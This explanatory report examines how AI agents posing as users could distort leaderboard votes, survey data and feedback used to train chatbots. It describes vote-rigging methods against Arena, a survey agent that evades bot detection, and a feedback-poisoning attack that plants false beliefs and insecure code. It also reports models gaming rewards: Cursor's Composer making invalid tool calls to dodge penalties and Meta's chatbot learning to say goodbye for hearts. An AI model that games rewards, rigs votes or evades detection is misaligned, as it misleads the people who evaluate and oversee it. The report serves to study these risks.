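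Even when answers are ranked within a question, an early answer or one by a well-known author can collect more votes regardless of its quality. Another result in the study points in the opposite direction. When 100 people compared AI-written answers with real ones, they preferred the AI-written answer in 60% of 134 pairs, even though they nearly always thought the real one looked more human.

People seem to reward different things when they scroll through a discussion than when asked to compare two answers. Agents that vote according to an AI model's taste would probably distort upvotes on a discussion site more than they would distort side-by-side comparisons.

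Users also know things that an AI judge does not, such as whether the code they were given ran. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much this knowledge helps a model correct its answers. They took 500 difficult requests with good answers and had a model plant four kinds of error, for example by swapping cause and effect. A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with feedback about the error and once without. Because the researchers knew the error, they could check whether each revision fixed it. They repeated the procedure with 1,000 real user complaints.

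Next, an AI judge compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The last column of the table covers only cases with a right answer, where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not.

| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% | 81% |
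| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped in every case, but the judge often missed the improvement. The judge could declare a tie, so a score of 34% does not mean it chose the faulty answer the other 66% of the time.

The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints. The researchers used another AI check to decide whether a revision had fixed the problem. Human annotators mostly agreed with it on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), but much less on real complaints (0.24). The check also counted a real complaint as resolved if the revision did what the user had asked, which favours revisions made with knowledge of the request.

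When Gemini 3 Flash judged another model's revisions, it chose correctly 88% of the time on errors that it could fix by itself and 72% of the time on errors that it could fix only with feedback. Agents' ratings of a chatbot built on a model like their own may be least reliable on the mistakes for which the chatbot most needs feedback. This is an inference, since the experiment did not involve agents using a live product.

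### Sellers who write for agents

An accurate measurement of how agents' choices differ from people's can go out of date, because sellers have a reason to exploit the difference. Allouah and colleagues asked an AI model to rewrite one product's title to appeal more to AI shoppers, without inventing any features. Products with rewritten titles gained an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points of market share, depending on the shopping model. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but a few had a very large one. One mousepad gained 22 points with GPT-4.1 after the rewrite added "large" to its title and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" forward. The same title gained 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and had no clear effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

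Some evidence suggests that real listings have changed in a similar way. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They asked GPT-5-mini to select or reject products based on their listings, then trained a smaller model to predict these decisions from the text. The more the text improves the predictions, the more usable information it contains for a machine. They measured this information in bits, where 0 means the text doesn't help and 1 means it settles an otherwise even choice.

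Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contained 0.645 bits of information. Later listings contained 0.143 bits more, which is 40% of the greatest possible increase. In a test with people, how well the listings predicted their choices barely changed (−0.015 bits, which is within the margin of error).

The researchers checked two other explanations for the increase. Having GPT-5-mini rephrase old listings added only 0.019 bits, so AI-polished prose accounts for little of it. Drug descriptions, which follow strict templates, showed no increase, so the method does not produce one for every kind of text from the period.

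The timing also suggests that sellers adapted. The information jumped after ChatGPT's release, declined, and rose again in late 2024, once ChatGPT could search live listings. *The Quiet Rewrite*, Chicago Booth's summary of the research, says the market adapted twice, but the evidence is observational and cannot establish why sellers changed their listings. Some may have copied successful competitors without thinking about AI.

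More information in a listing can also make it easier for a machine to reject the product, so it does not always lead to more sales. Among listings that the AI would select, one extra bit of information was associated with 15.5% more reviews, a rough proxy for sales, after controlling for the seller and the age of the listing. At that rate, the average increase of 0.143 bits would correspond to about 2% more reviews.

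For a company that corrects its data for agents' habits, the direction of the change matters more than its size. Suppose it finds that agents pay too much attention to the word "waterproof" and gives less weight to their clicks on jackets described that way. Once sellers notice that the word attracts agents, they will use it for every jacket that qualifies, and agents will choose between those jackets on some other basis. The company would then have to measure the gap between agents' and people's choices again, even though neither the agents nor its customers had changed.

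### When matching averages are enough

Agents sometimes match people closely. In the other half of their study, Kim and colleagues simulated shoppers using the purchase records of American households. The AI models received a description of each household and how often it bought various kinds of goods, then planned shopping trips and chose products from pictures of shelves. A product category in a simulated basket appeared in 29.1% of the household's actual later trips, compared with 28.8% for categories in one of its real earlier baskets.

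Some of this agreement arises because the models received the households' own purchase rates. In a harder test, they received only average rates for an age group and a written description of the household. The simulated differences between groups, such as richer and poorer households, correlated with the real ones at 0.25 to 0.30, compared with 0.13 for a conventional statistical model trained on 383 other households. In Taiwan, customers who lived far from a shop bought 1.33 times as many items per trip as those who lived nearby, and the ratio among simulated shoppers was 1.30.

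These are the same three models that favoured the top of the picture. They also favoured products labelled "A". The label multiplied the odds that they would choose a product by between 2.3 and 8.8. Such habits may barely change the total for a category, because they mainly affect which product the model picks within it, but they matter a great deal to a company that wants to know which product people prefer.

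Training agents on human behaviour can bring them closer to individual people. Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *AlignUSER*, trained a model on records of real sessions and had it explain why the person's action was better than the alternatives. They then asked the agents which films their human counterparts had watched. When the person had watched half of the films on a list, the agents identified 80% of those films, but when the person had watched only one in ten, they identified 43%. A real catalogue is closer to the second case. The agents that customers send to shops have usually not been trained on the customer's own history.

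Agents that match people on average are enough when a company needs only the average, has checked it against people, and expects conditions to stay the same. For example, a supermarket deciding how much milk to order could use simulated shoppers that have predicted milk sales well.

A match between agents' and people's overall percentages is not enough when a company wants to change something or serve individual customers. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Buecheler and colleagues tested, chose the first product in about 97% of trials. Because the researchers showed each product first half the time, the model chose each one about 50% of the time. A group of people evenly divided between a light jacket and a warm one would produce the same figure. But if a shop moved the light jacket to the top of the page, nearly all the agents would buy it, while most of the people who wanted a warm jacket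 would still choose the warm one. The shop also couldn't learn from the agents' purchases which customers feel the cold.

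## Tests of public votes and paid ratings

Arena, the site where visitors vote between two AI answers, ranks some models so closely that a few votes can change their order. Arena releases part of its voting data, which researchers have used to calculate how many votes this takes. They know much less about how many of Arena's votes come from software, but several teams have tried to count the AI respondents in paid surveys.

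### How close the top of the ranking is

In the week of 16 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. Gemini 4 Argon was second, 7 points behind, and the models in seventh to tenth place were within 2 points of one another. On Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so a model with a 7-point lead should win about 51% of direct contests, and one with a 2-point lead about 50.3%.

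A small number of votes could change the top ranking on Arena, despite the site's size. In mid-2026, Arena's *$100M in eight months* reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million visitors a month, but those votes are spread over many models and several leaderboards. In an early September edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the top text model, Claude Fable 5, had 27,189 votes and a 2-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6. A rough calculation with the Bradley–Terry formula suggests that about 160 more votes against Fable 5 would have erased that lead, if its opponents were about as strong as it was.

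Fable 5's margin of error was 5 points, so a careful reader would have called the two models tied. But that margin accounts only for chance, not for votes that are all biased in the same direction.

### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues from MIT and IBM asked how many votes they would have to remove from a ranking to change the model in first place. They estimated how much each vote influenced the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the whole ranking. The recalculation is exact, so every change they report is real, but their search can miss smaller sets of votes that would have the same effect.

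In an older set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing just two (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Upsets like these count heavily, as they do in a reward model. If a strong model is expected to beat a weak one 95% of the time, it needs 19 wins over that opponent to balance one loss.

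The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* quotes Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggesting that such voters may have misclicked or not been paying attention.

The same test on other rankings gave these results:

| Ranking | Who judged | Votes removed to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
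| Chatbot Arena | AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judges | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench is a set of 80 questions written to tell models apart. Huang and colleagues think its rankings are stable because of its questions and expert judges, but it also ranks only six models, which leaves less room for near-ties. They found no consistent difference between human and AI judges in how fragile the rankings were.

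These results are worst cases. Removing two votes at random from 57,477 would almost never change anything. Sports rankings can be fragile too, and removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top NBA team. The test shows that a few unusual votes can decide first place when the leaders are nearly equal, but not that any of those votes came from software.

### Adding votes on purpose

Two other teams simulated an attacker who adds votes to promote a particular model. Both worked offline with about 1.7 million of Arena's past votes, so neither affected the real leaderboard.

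Because Arena hides the models' names, an attacker first has to recognise which model wrote an answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers from Google and several universities, reports that an attacker can do this with more than 95% accuracy, because models differ in their choice of words. In the paper's simulation, 696 votes moved the second-placed model to first, and 3,127 moved the fifth-placed model to first. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. The last of 129 models needed 381 votes to climb four places.

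The favoured model appears in few contests, so the simulated attacker had to submit about 45,000 questions to get enough chances to cast the 696 votes. That much activity gives Arena more opportunity to notice the attack.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, by Rui Min and colleagues, describes a more efficient approach. The Bradley–Terry formula links all the scores, so a vote between two models also slightly shifts the standing of models not in the contest. An attacker can therefore use every contest. Min and colleagues write in their summary that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank, but their main tests used 20,000, which raised models by about ten places on average. When the attacker voted only in contests where the favoured model appeared, the same number of contests raised models by about four places. The two teams' totals are not directly comparable,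 because Min and colleagues count every contest the attacker enters, while the Google-led team's 696 excludes contests without the favoured model.

Arena's scores are linked, so agents that vote there in large numbers can change the rank of a model whose answers they have never seen, even when nobody is cheating.

Recognising models has since become easier. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, trained an AI model to tell which of two answers a particular model had written. On questions from Arena users, it was right 91% of the time for GPT-4o, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Simple word counts were right 71% of the time for GPT-4o. In a simulation, the better recognition reduced the number of contests an attacker had to enter by only about 19% compared with earlier methods, so most of the danger already existed in 2025.

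Companies may not need to recognise their own models by style. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that Arena tells companies when it starts testing their unreleased models and which codenames it gives them, which could make manipulation easier.

### What Arena has done, and what it has found

The Google-led team warned Arena in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defences. Arena already had bot protection from Cloudflare, limits on each user's activity, and a check for users whose votes looked abnormal. It was adding Google's reCAPTCHA test and a login. The team estimated that rigging would cost about $440 if Arena had no defences, and that these measures would raise the price substantially. The measures cannot rule out rigging, because an attacker could hire real people to vote.

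When the study appeared in early 2025, Arena knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. The best public evidence that automated votes can get through is a test that Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) describe in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. On 13 October 2024, they used a program to submit 100 questions to the live site and vote on the answers, and it got past the bot checks. They made every vote a tie to avoid distorting the results. Arena has changed since then, so the same program may not work now.

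Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has no rule about votes from AI agents, and the site's *FAQ* invites users to vote as often as they like, so someone who lets a browser agent compare answers for them may not consider it cheating. The agent would use that person's login and computer, which makes bot checks and account limits less likely to stop it.

Arena corrects for some voting habits. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has turned 10% of ordinary chats into contests between two models since March 2026, and these votes have counted since May. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to its formula. As with click models, such a correction would fit badly if many of the voters were agents with their own position biases.

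A newer leaderboard, Agent Arena, relies less on votes. Since June it has ranked models on user behaviour, such as whether users download the files a model makes or ask it to try again. This avoids rigged votes, but agent users can also download files and ask for retries.

### Agents that vote with no aim

Most agents that might vote on a site like Arena would have no interest in who wins. Zhao and colleagues tested the simplest case, random voting, by replacing some votes in a set of 55,000 with random ones. With 1% random votes, two of their three test models kept their rank and the third fell two places. With 10%, one model rose five places, one fell five and one kept its rank. When 10% of votes were instead cast to favour one of the three models, that model rose in every case.

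Random votes move every result closer to 50–50 but do not favour either model. If people prefer model A to model B 55% of the time and a tenth of the votes are coin flips, A wins 54.5% of the time. On average the two models stay in the same order, although chance can reverse it when they are close. This is consistent with one test model rising and another falling.

Real agents are unlikely to vote at random, because they share the tendencies of the AI model they run on. The table shows what share of the votes between two models, A and B, would have to come from software to produce a tie if people prefer A 51% of the time, as the November scores imply for Arena's top two models.

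| How the software votes | Share needed for a tie |
|---|---|
| Always for B, on purpose | 2% |
| For A only 30% of the time, out of habit | 5% |
| At random | No share is enough, on average |

Agents that share a habit affect votes much more like a rigging campaign than like random noise, even though nobody intends the result. Cho and Kim's findings suggest one way this could happen. If each model's answers have a recognisable style, agents that prefer one style would keep voting for the same model. Nobody has tested this on Arena.

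Such votes would also be hard to identify, because sincere people disagree so much. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students clear criteria and unlimited time to compare answers to open-ended questions. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An unusual vote is therefore weak evidence that the voter was careless or an agent.

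### Paid raters

Companies that distrust feedback from their users often turn to paid raters, as Meta did for its chatbot characters. If those raters use a chatbot to do the work, the company loses the human judgements it could have used to check the feedback from its product.

In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a text classifier, they estimated that 33 to 46% of the summaries were probably AI-written. The study was small and chatbots were new then, but a more recent review, *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, still puts reported use of language models in text-heavy crowd work at nearly one third.

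The review rates writing tasks as the riskiest and studies that supervise participants or check their identity as safer. Choosing between two answers requires no writing, so raters have less reason to use AI for it. But reading two long answers carefully is still work, and a rater who asks a chatbot which one is better leaves a record that looks entirely human, because a real person still clicks the choice from their own account.

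### AI respondents in surveys

Surveys usually include attention checks, questions with an obvious right answer that catch people who are not reading. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes surveys. It imitates mouse movements, hesitation and typing errors, and it evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a person.

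Other researchers accept that agents can pass as people in surveys but doubt that many do. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* summarises their case. It begins with a 2022 paper in which Webb and Tangney concluded that less than 3% of the responses to their MTurk survey came from humans. Justin Sulik, who co-wrote a reply, objects that they used raw data without basic quality checks, counted people who never finished the survey and treated a failed attention check as a sign of a bot. People fail such checks too, especially in a long, boring survey that pays badly. Sulik expects 5 to 10% of the data from any platform to be junk.

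Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, investigated the supposed bots in studies between 2018 and 2023. Litman's team showed pictures of everyday objects to MTurk workers with a record of submitting bad data. When an object had different names in American and Indian English, such as "eggplant" and "brinjal", 96% of these workers gave the Indian name. The team then interviewed suspicious respondents by video and found real people, many with poor English, who were filling in surveys for money. It also found online groups where people traded MTurk accounts.

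This is strong evidence about bad data in those years, but the studies ended before AI agents could easily operate a browser. The people who bought accounts to answer surveys by hand could now run agents on those accounts. Westwood agrees that people rushing to get paid are probably still the most common problem.

### How many AI respondents researchers have found

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) developed tests that separated verified people from three AI agents, then used them on seven platforms. The Association for Psychological Science reports the failure rates for three of these platforms. The last column is this report's calculation, which assumes that every agent fails the tests and that ordinary respondents fail as often as verified people do.

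| Respondents | Failed the tests | Implied share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Verified people | 2% | 0% |
| Prolific | 6% | 4% |
| CloudResearch | 10% | 8% |
| MTurk | 40% | 39% |

Either assumption could be wrong. The true shares of agents are lower if careless people or those with poor English fail more often than the verified group, and higher if some agents pass.

The survey company Prolific reports much lower numbers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. In an open letter, Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, describes what may be the same study, with 5,200 participants, and says detection rates were 1% or lower everywhere except MTurk.

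Prolific paid for the study that Retraction Watch describes and built the detector. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) notes that Prolific also advertises its participants as "100% human", so it has an interest in a low number. Litman has a similar interest in saying that CloudResearch can identify agents with almost complete accuracy. The 10% failure rate on CloudResearch in the independent test doesn't disprove that claim, since the participants who failed might have been careless humans.

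Bradley adds that the flagged responses looked more like old-fashioned scripts than AI agents. When Prolific's researchers ran AI agents through the survey, the agents scored at or above the human average on nearly every measure of quality. That supports Bradley's view that agents are rare, if the detector would have caught them. It also means screening for poor answers would remove careless people and leave the agents in.

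In all these sources, MTurk is much worse than the other platforms. Estimates for the others range from under 1% to about 8%, and much of that range comes from differences between the tests.

### Ratings that nobody is paid to give

People cheat on surveys because each response earns money. Shops usually pay nothing for star ratings, so the share of survey panel responses that come from agents is a poor guide to the share of ratings that do. A customer who sends an agent to buy a jacket has little reason to have it rate the jacket too, but sellers have a reason to fake ratings of their own products.

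Unpaid ratings have a different weakness. Few people leave them, so a small number of agents can supply a large share. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 sessions, 2% of them from agents, and one person in a hundred leaves a rating. People contribute 98 ratings. If one agent in ten also leaves a rating, agents contribute 20, or 17% of the total. If every agent does, perhaps because the page asks for a rating and the agent treats the request as part of its task, they contribute 200, or 67%. There is no published count of how often agents leave ratings on live products, so a company cannot tell from its traffic alone which case applies.

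The survey researchers' methods are more useful to a company with a live product than their percentages. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues first tested verified people and found that about 2% of them failed. Without that step, they might have counted all of the 6% who failed on Prolific as agents, when a third of those failures could be ordinary human error. A company can likewise test a sample of its own users whom it has verified as human. It cannot easily copy the attention checks, because a star rating or a thumbs-up has no room for a trick question.

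Sulik's point about boring surveys also applies to products. When a shop interrupts its customers to ask for a rating, some real people will click carelessly, and removing every agent from the data would not remove those clicks.

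## What happens to models trained on live feedback

Careless or automated feedback can do more damage once a company trains a model on it, because training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned good feedback, including behaviour that helped nobody. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Cursor, Meta and OpenAI have each described problems of this kind in their own products. None of their accounts separates agents' feedback from people's, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

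### A coding model that changes every five hours

Cursor is a programming tool with its own AI model, Composer, which writes and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 Cursor report by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trains Composer on its users' reactions. Cursor releases a version of Composer, converts what users do next into rewards, adjusts the model and runs automated tests on it. If the tests show no significant loss of quality, the new version replaces the old one. The cycle takes about five hours.

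Cursor tracks reactions such as whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the measure of surviving edits rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

Composer also learned two ways to exploit its reward. The first involved tool calls, which it often has to make to do things like read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

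In the other hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, and it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made it better to stop asking and start editing, so the share of replies with edits fell steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the fall in their monitoring data and changed the reward.

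In both cases Composer avoided a penalty by producing something the reward did not count. A company that discards feedback from suspected agents could create a similar loophole if the model's behaviour affects which sessions look automated.

### Hearts, thumbs-ups and goodbyes

Meta had similar trouble with a signal that looked more straightforward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a version of the company's chatbot partly on "love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Users attach one to only about 0.1% of replies. The team chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later.

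The researchers first trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. They then trained three chatbots on a reward that combined this prediction with scores for helpfulness and safety, changing only the weight of the prediction, and tested them on live users.

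| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to end a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye. When trained with the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes answered unclear messages with repeated goodbyes. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

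Users did give more hearts, as the classifier predicted. But they often used a heart to end the chat, so it was a mistake to treat it as a judgement of the reply. Han and colleagues also found that the classifier was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

As mentioned earlier, the Meta team behind the company's AI characters relies mainly on trained annotators and does not optimise its chatbot directly on such signals. Nie and colleagues give four reasons for avoiding this:

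- Users tend to skip the thumbs-up after an early clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-ups favours long answers over questions.
- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score well by recognising the use instead of judging the reply.
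- Reward models rely too heavily on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

Cursor's reward led to too many clarifying questions, while Meta's signals led to too few. The direction of the error depends on how a company turns behaviour into a reward, so a fix for one product may not suit another.

The Meta team's other reason was the failure of version 12, the one release that did not beat the baseline in live tests. Engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Before release, a reward model had scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from users, but in only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. The team concluded that the chatbot had learned to score well on the reward model rather than to please users, and now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

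### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Because the other changes included how the model used its memory of past conversations, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the problem came from the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

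Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The A/B tests measured thumbs-ups, side-by-side preferences and usage, which overlap with the ratings the model had trained on. A test like this is unlikely to expose a fault in those ratings. For the same reason, if agents had supplied some of the training feedback and also took part in the A/B test, the model would tend to score well for whatever they had taught it.

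### What agents would do to these rewards

No company has reported how agents affect these rewards. The effects described here are inferences from how each reward works, and the agents' behaviour is hypothetical.

An agent that accepts every edit makes good and bad edits look more alike in the feedback. Suppose people keep 80% of Composer's good edits and 40% of its bad ones, and agents keep everything. If agents handle 30% of the edits, 86% of good edits and 58% of bad ones are kept. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 28, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. An agent that tests the code before accepting it could widen the gap, because it might judge edits better than a hurried person.

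An agent that never reacts also affects the data. In Meta's classifier, a reply without a heart counts as a negative example. This does little harm if it lowers all scores equally, because training compares several replies to the same prompt. It does more harm if agents ask for different things than people do. If agents mostly request tables, for example, the classifier will learn that tables rarely get hearts, and the chatbot may start to avoid tables even when people ask for them.

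Agents that do react could matter more, because hearts are even rarer than the unpaid ratings discussed earlier. The 28% increase in Meta's experiment was only 280 extra hearts per million messages. If agents sent 1% of the messages and gave a heart to every tenth reply, they would give about as many hearts as all the human users combined.

A reward based on the prediction that a user will continue the conversation within ten minutes has a different weakness. An agent with an unfinished task will nearly always write again. Suppose a task can be finished with one complete reply or four partial ones. The complete reply gets no further message, but three of the four partial replies do, so the reward would favour partial replies. People also write again when an answer is incomplete, but many give up when a chatbot wastes their time, and an agent may not.

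### How much bad feedback changes a model

Random errors in feedback do little harm to training until their share gets large. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), researchers trained models on preference labels with a known share of errors. As long as fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of errors reduced performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could reduce it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but it made the model worse at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

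*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reward models. Accuracy on a standard test was 80% when a quarter of the labels were random, 76% when half were and 72% when three-quarters were. It fell to 53%, close to guessing, when all the labels were random. The percentages of bad labels in the two papers aren't directly comparable, because a random choice between two answers is right about half the time. If half the labels are random, only about a quarter are wrong.

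*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model, deteriorated quickly as the share of reversed labels grew. Methods designed for unreliable labels deteriorated less.

Agents' errors are unlikely to be random, though. In the research that Zhang and colleagues review, AI judges favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers from their own model family. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about how human raters' condition affects their judgements, argues that a reward model tends to learn errors that all point in the same direction, and that further training can then make them more visible. Its example is a shift from 50% to 53% in the preference for one answer over another.

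Agents could easily cause a shift of that size. Suppose people have no preference between a long answer and a short one, but agents choose the long one 65% of the time. If agents cast 20% of the votes, the long answer wins 53% of them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives it a lead of only 0.12 points. But if a company then trains a chatbot with RLHF, the best solution to the usual objective multiplies the odds of the long answer by

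e^(score gap / β)

where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the chatbot started out giving each answer half the time and β is 0.1, it would end up giving the long answer 77% of the time. This is the theoretical optimum, and real training may stop well short of it.

### Planted feedback

People who plant feedback can change a model with far fewer records. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that needs only a chat window and a thumbs-up button. The attacker tells the chatbot to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one, then upvotes the false statement when it appears. The company later trains the model on this feedback along with everyone else's.

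In one experiment, 10% of 2,000 feedback records promoted the false claim that an animal called a "wag" exists. Before training, the model chose such claims in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it chose them in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had also included a question such as "What is a Wag?" in the planted requests. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check would probably have missed the problem.

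The number of planted records mattered more than their share. In the test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time when trained with 100 planted records among 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% with no planted records. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the planted records all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and does not counteract them.

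The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. Even when half of 10,000 records were planted, the model repeated the false claim in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception. After training with 200 planted records, the model switched off a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. The researchers conclude that it is easier to strengthen a model's existing tendencies than to override what it has learned.

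These were small models and deliberate attacks, but ordinary agents could produce the same pattern without intending harm. If thousands of agents give similar feedback on one kind of request, such as comparing flight prices, they may determine how the chatbot handles it even if only a tiny share of all feedback comes from agents. A company would therefore need to know how much of the feedback on each kind of request comes from agents. Agents would also be more likely to reinforce habits that models already have, such as flattery or long lists, than to teach them new falsehoods.

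### How the mix of raters steers a model

A model can also change because of who its ordinary users are. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on feedback from different audiences. One audience was 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other had the opposite mix. The feedback was synthetic but based on how members of each party had answered real surveys.

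They then asked both models in each pair 160 new questions on which the parties disagree strongly. The models chose different answers on 12% to 41% of the questions, depending on the model family. In all 15 runs, the model with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats than the other model's. One model family, Qwen, also gave different answers on political topics that the researchers had left out of the training data.

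Some of these differences come from chance, because two training runs never produce exactly the same model, so the consistent direction is better evidence than the percentages. The 90–10 split was also deliberately extreme, and lighter training reduced the differences to 3–4% in the two model families where the researchers tried it.

A smaller experiment, with one run per setting, tested what happens when the mix or the amount of feedback changes. When the number of simulated users per question rose from 10 to 50, the share of questions on which the two models differed grew from 20.6% to 32.9%, although the mix of users stayed the same. More feedback made the difference between the audiences clearer to the models. When the researchers gradually replaced each audience's feedback with feedback from the general population, the models became more alike:

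| Feedback from the general population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The last figure gives a rough idea of how much two models differ by chance, since both learned from the same population.

The same thing could happen with agents and people in place of Democrats and Republicans. If agents and people prefer different answers, two chatbots that started out identical would drift apart if one had many agent users and the other had few. Since the drift shrank steadily as the audiences became more alike, even a small share of agents may have some effect.

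### When AI plays every user

Some developers already train assistants on conversations in which an AI model plays the user, which is the closest measured equivalent to a product where every user is an agent. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of simulated user. One was an ordinary language model told to act like a person, and the other was the same model after further training on messages from real chatbot users. Two AI judges scored the conversations, so the assistants' training differed only in how the simulated user behaved.

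The assistant that practised with the role-playing model earned higher and higher scores in training. But when 283 people compared it with the original, untrained assistant, it won only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant that practised with the more realistic simulated user won 58.1% of the time, so the result depended on how closely the simulated user behaved like a person. Using a larger role-playing model did not help.

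Suh and colleagues blame the role-playing model for behaving more cooperatively and being better organised than a real person. An assistant that talks only to simulated users like this gets no training on conversations with confused or impatient ones. Agents on live products may write similarly, although they have real tasks and are not pretending to be people.

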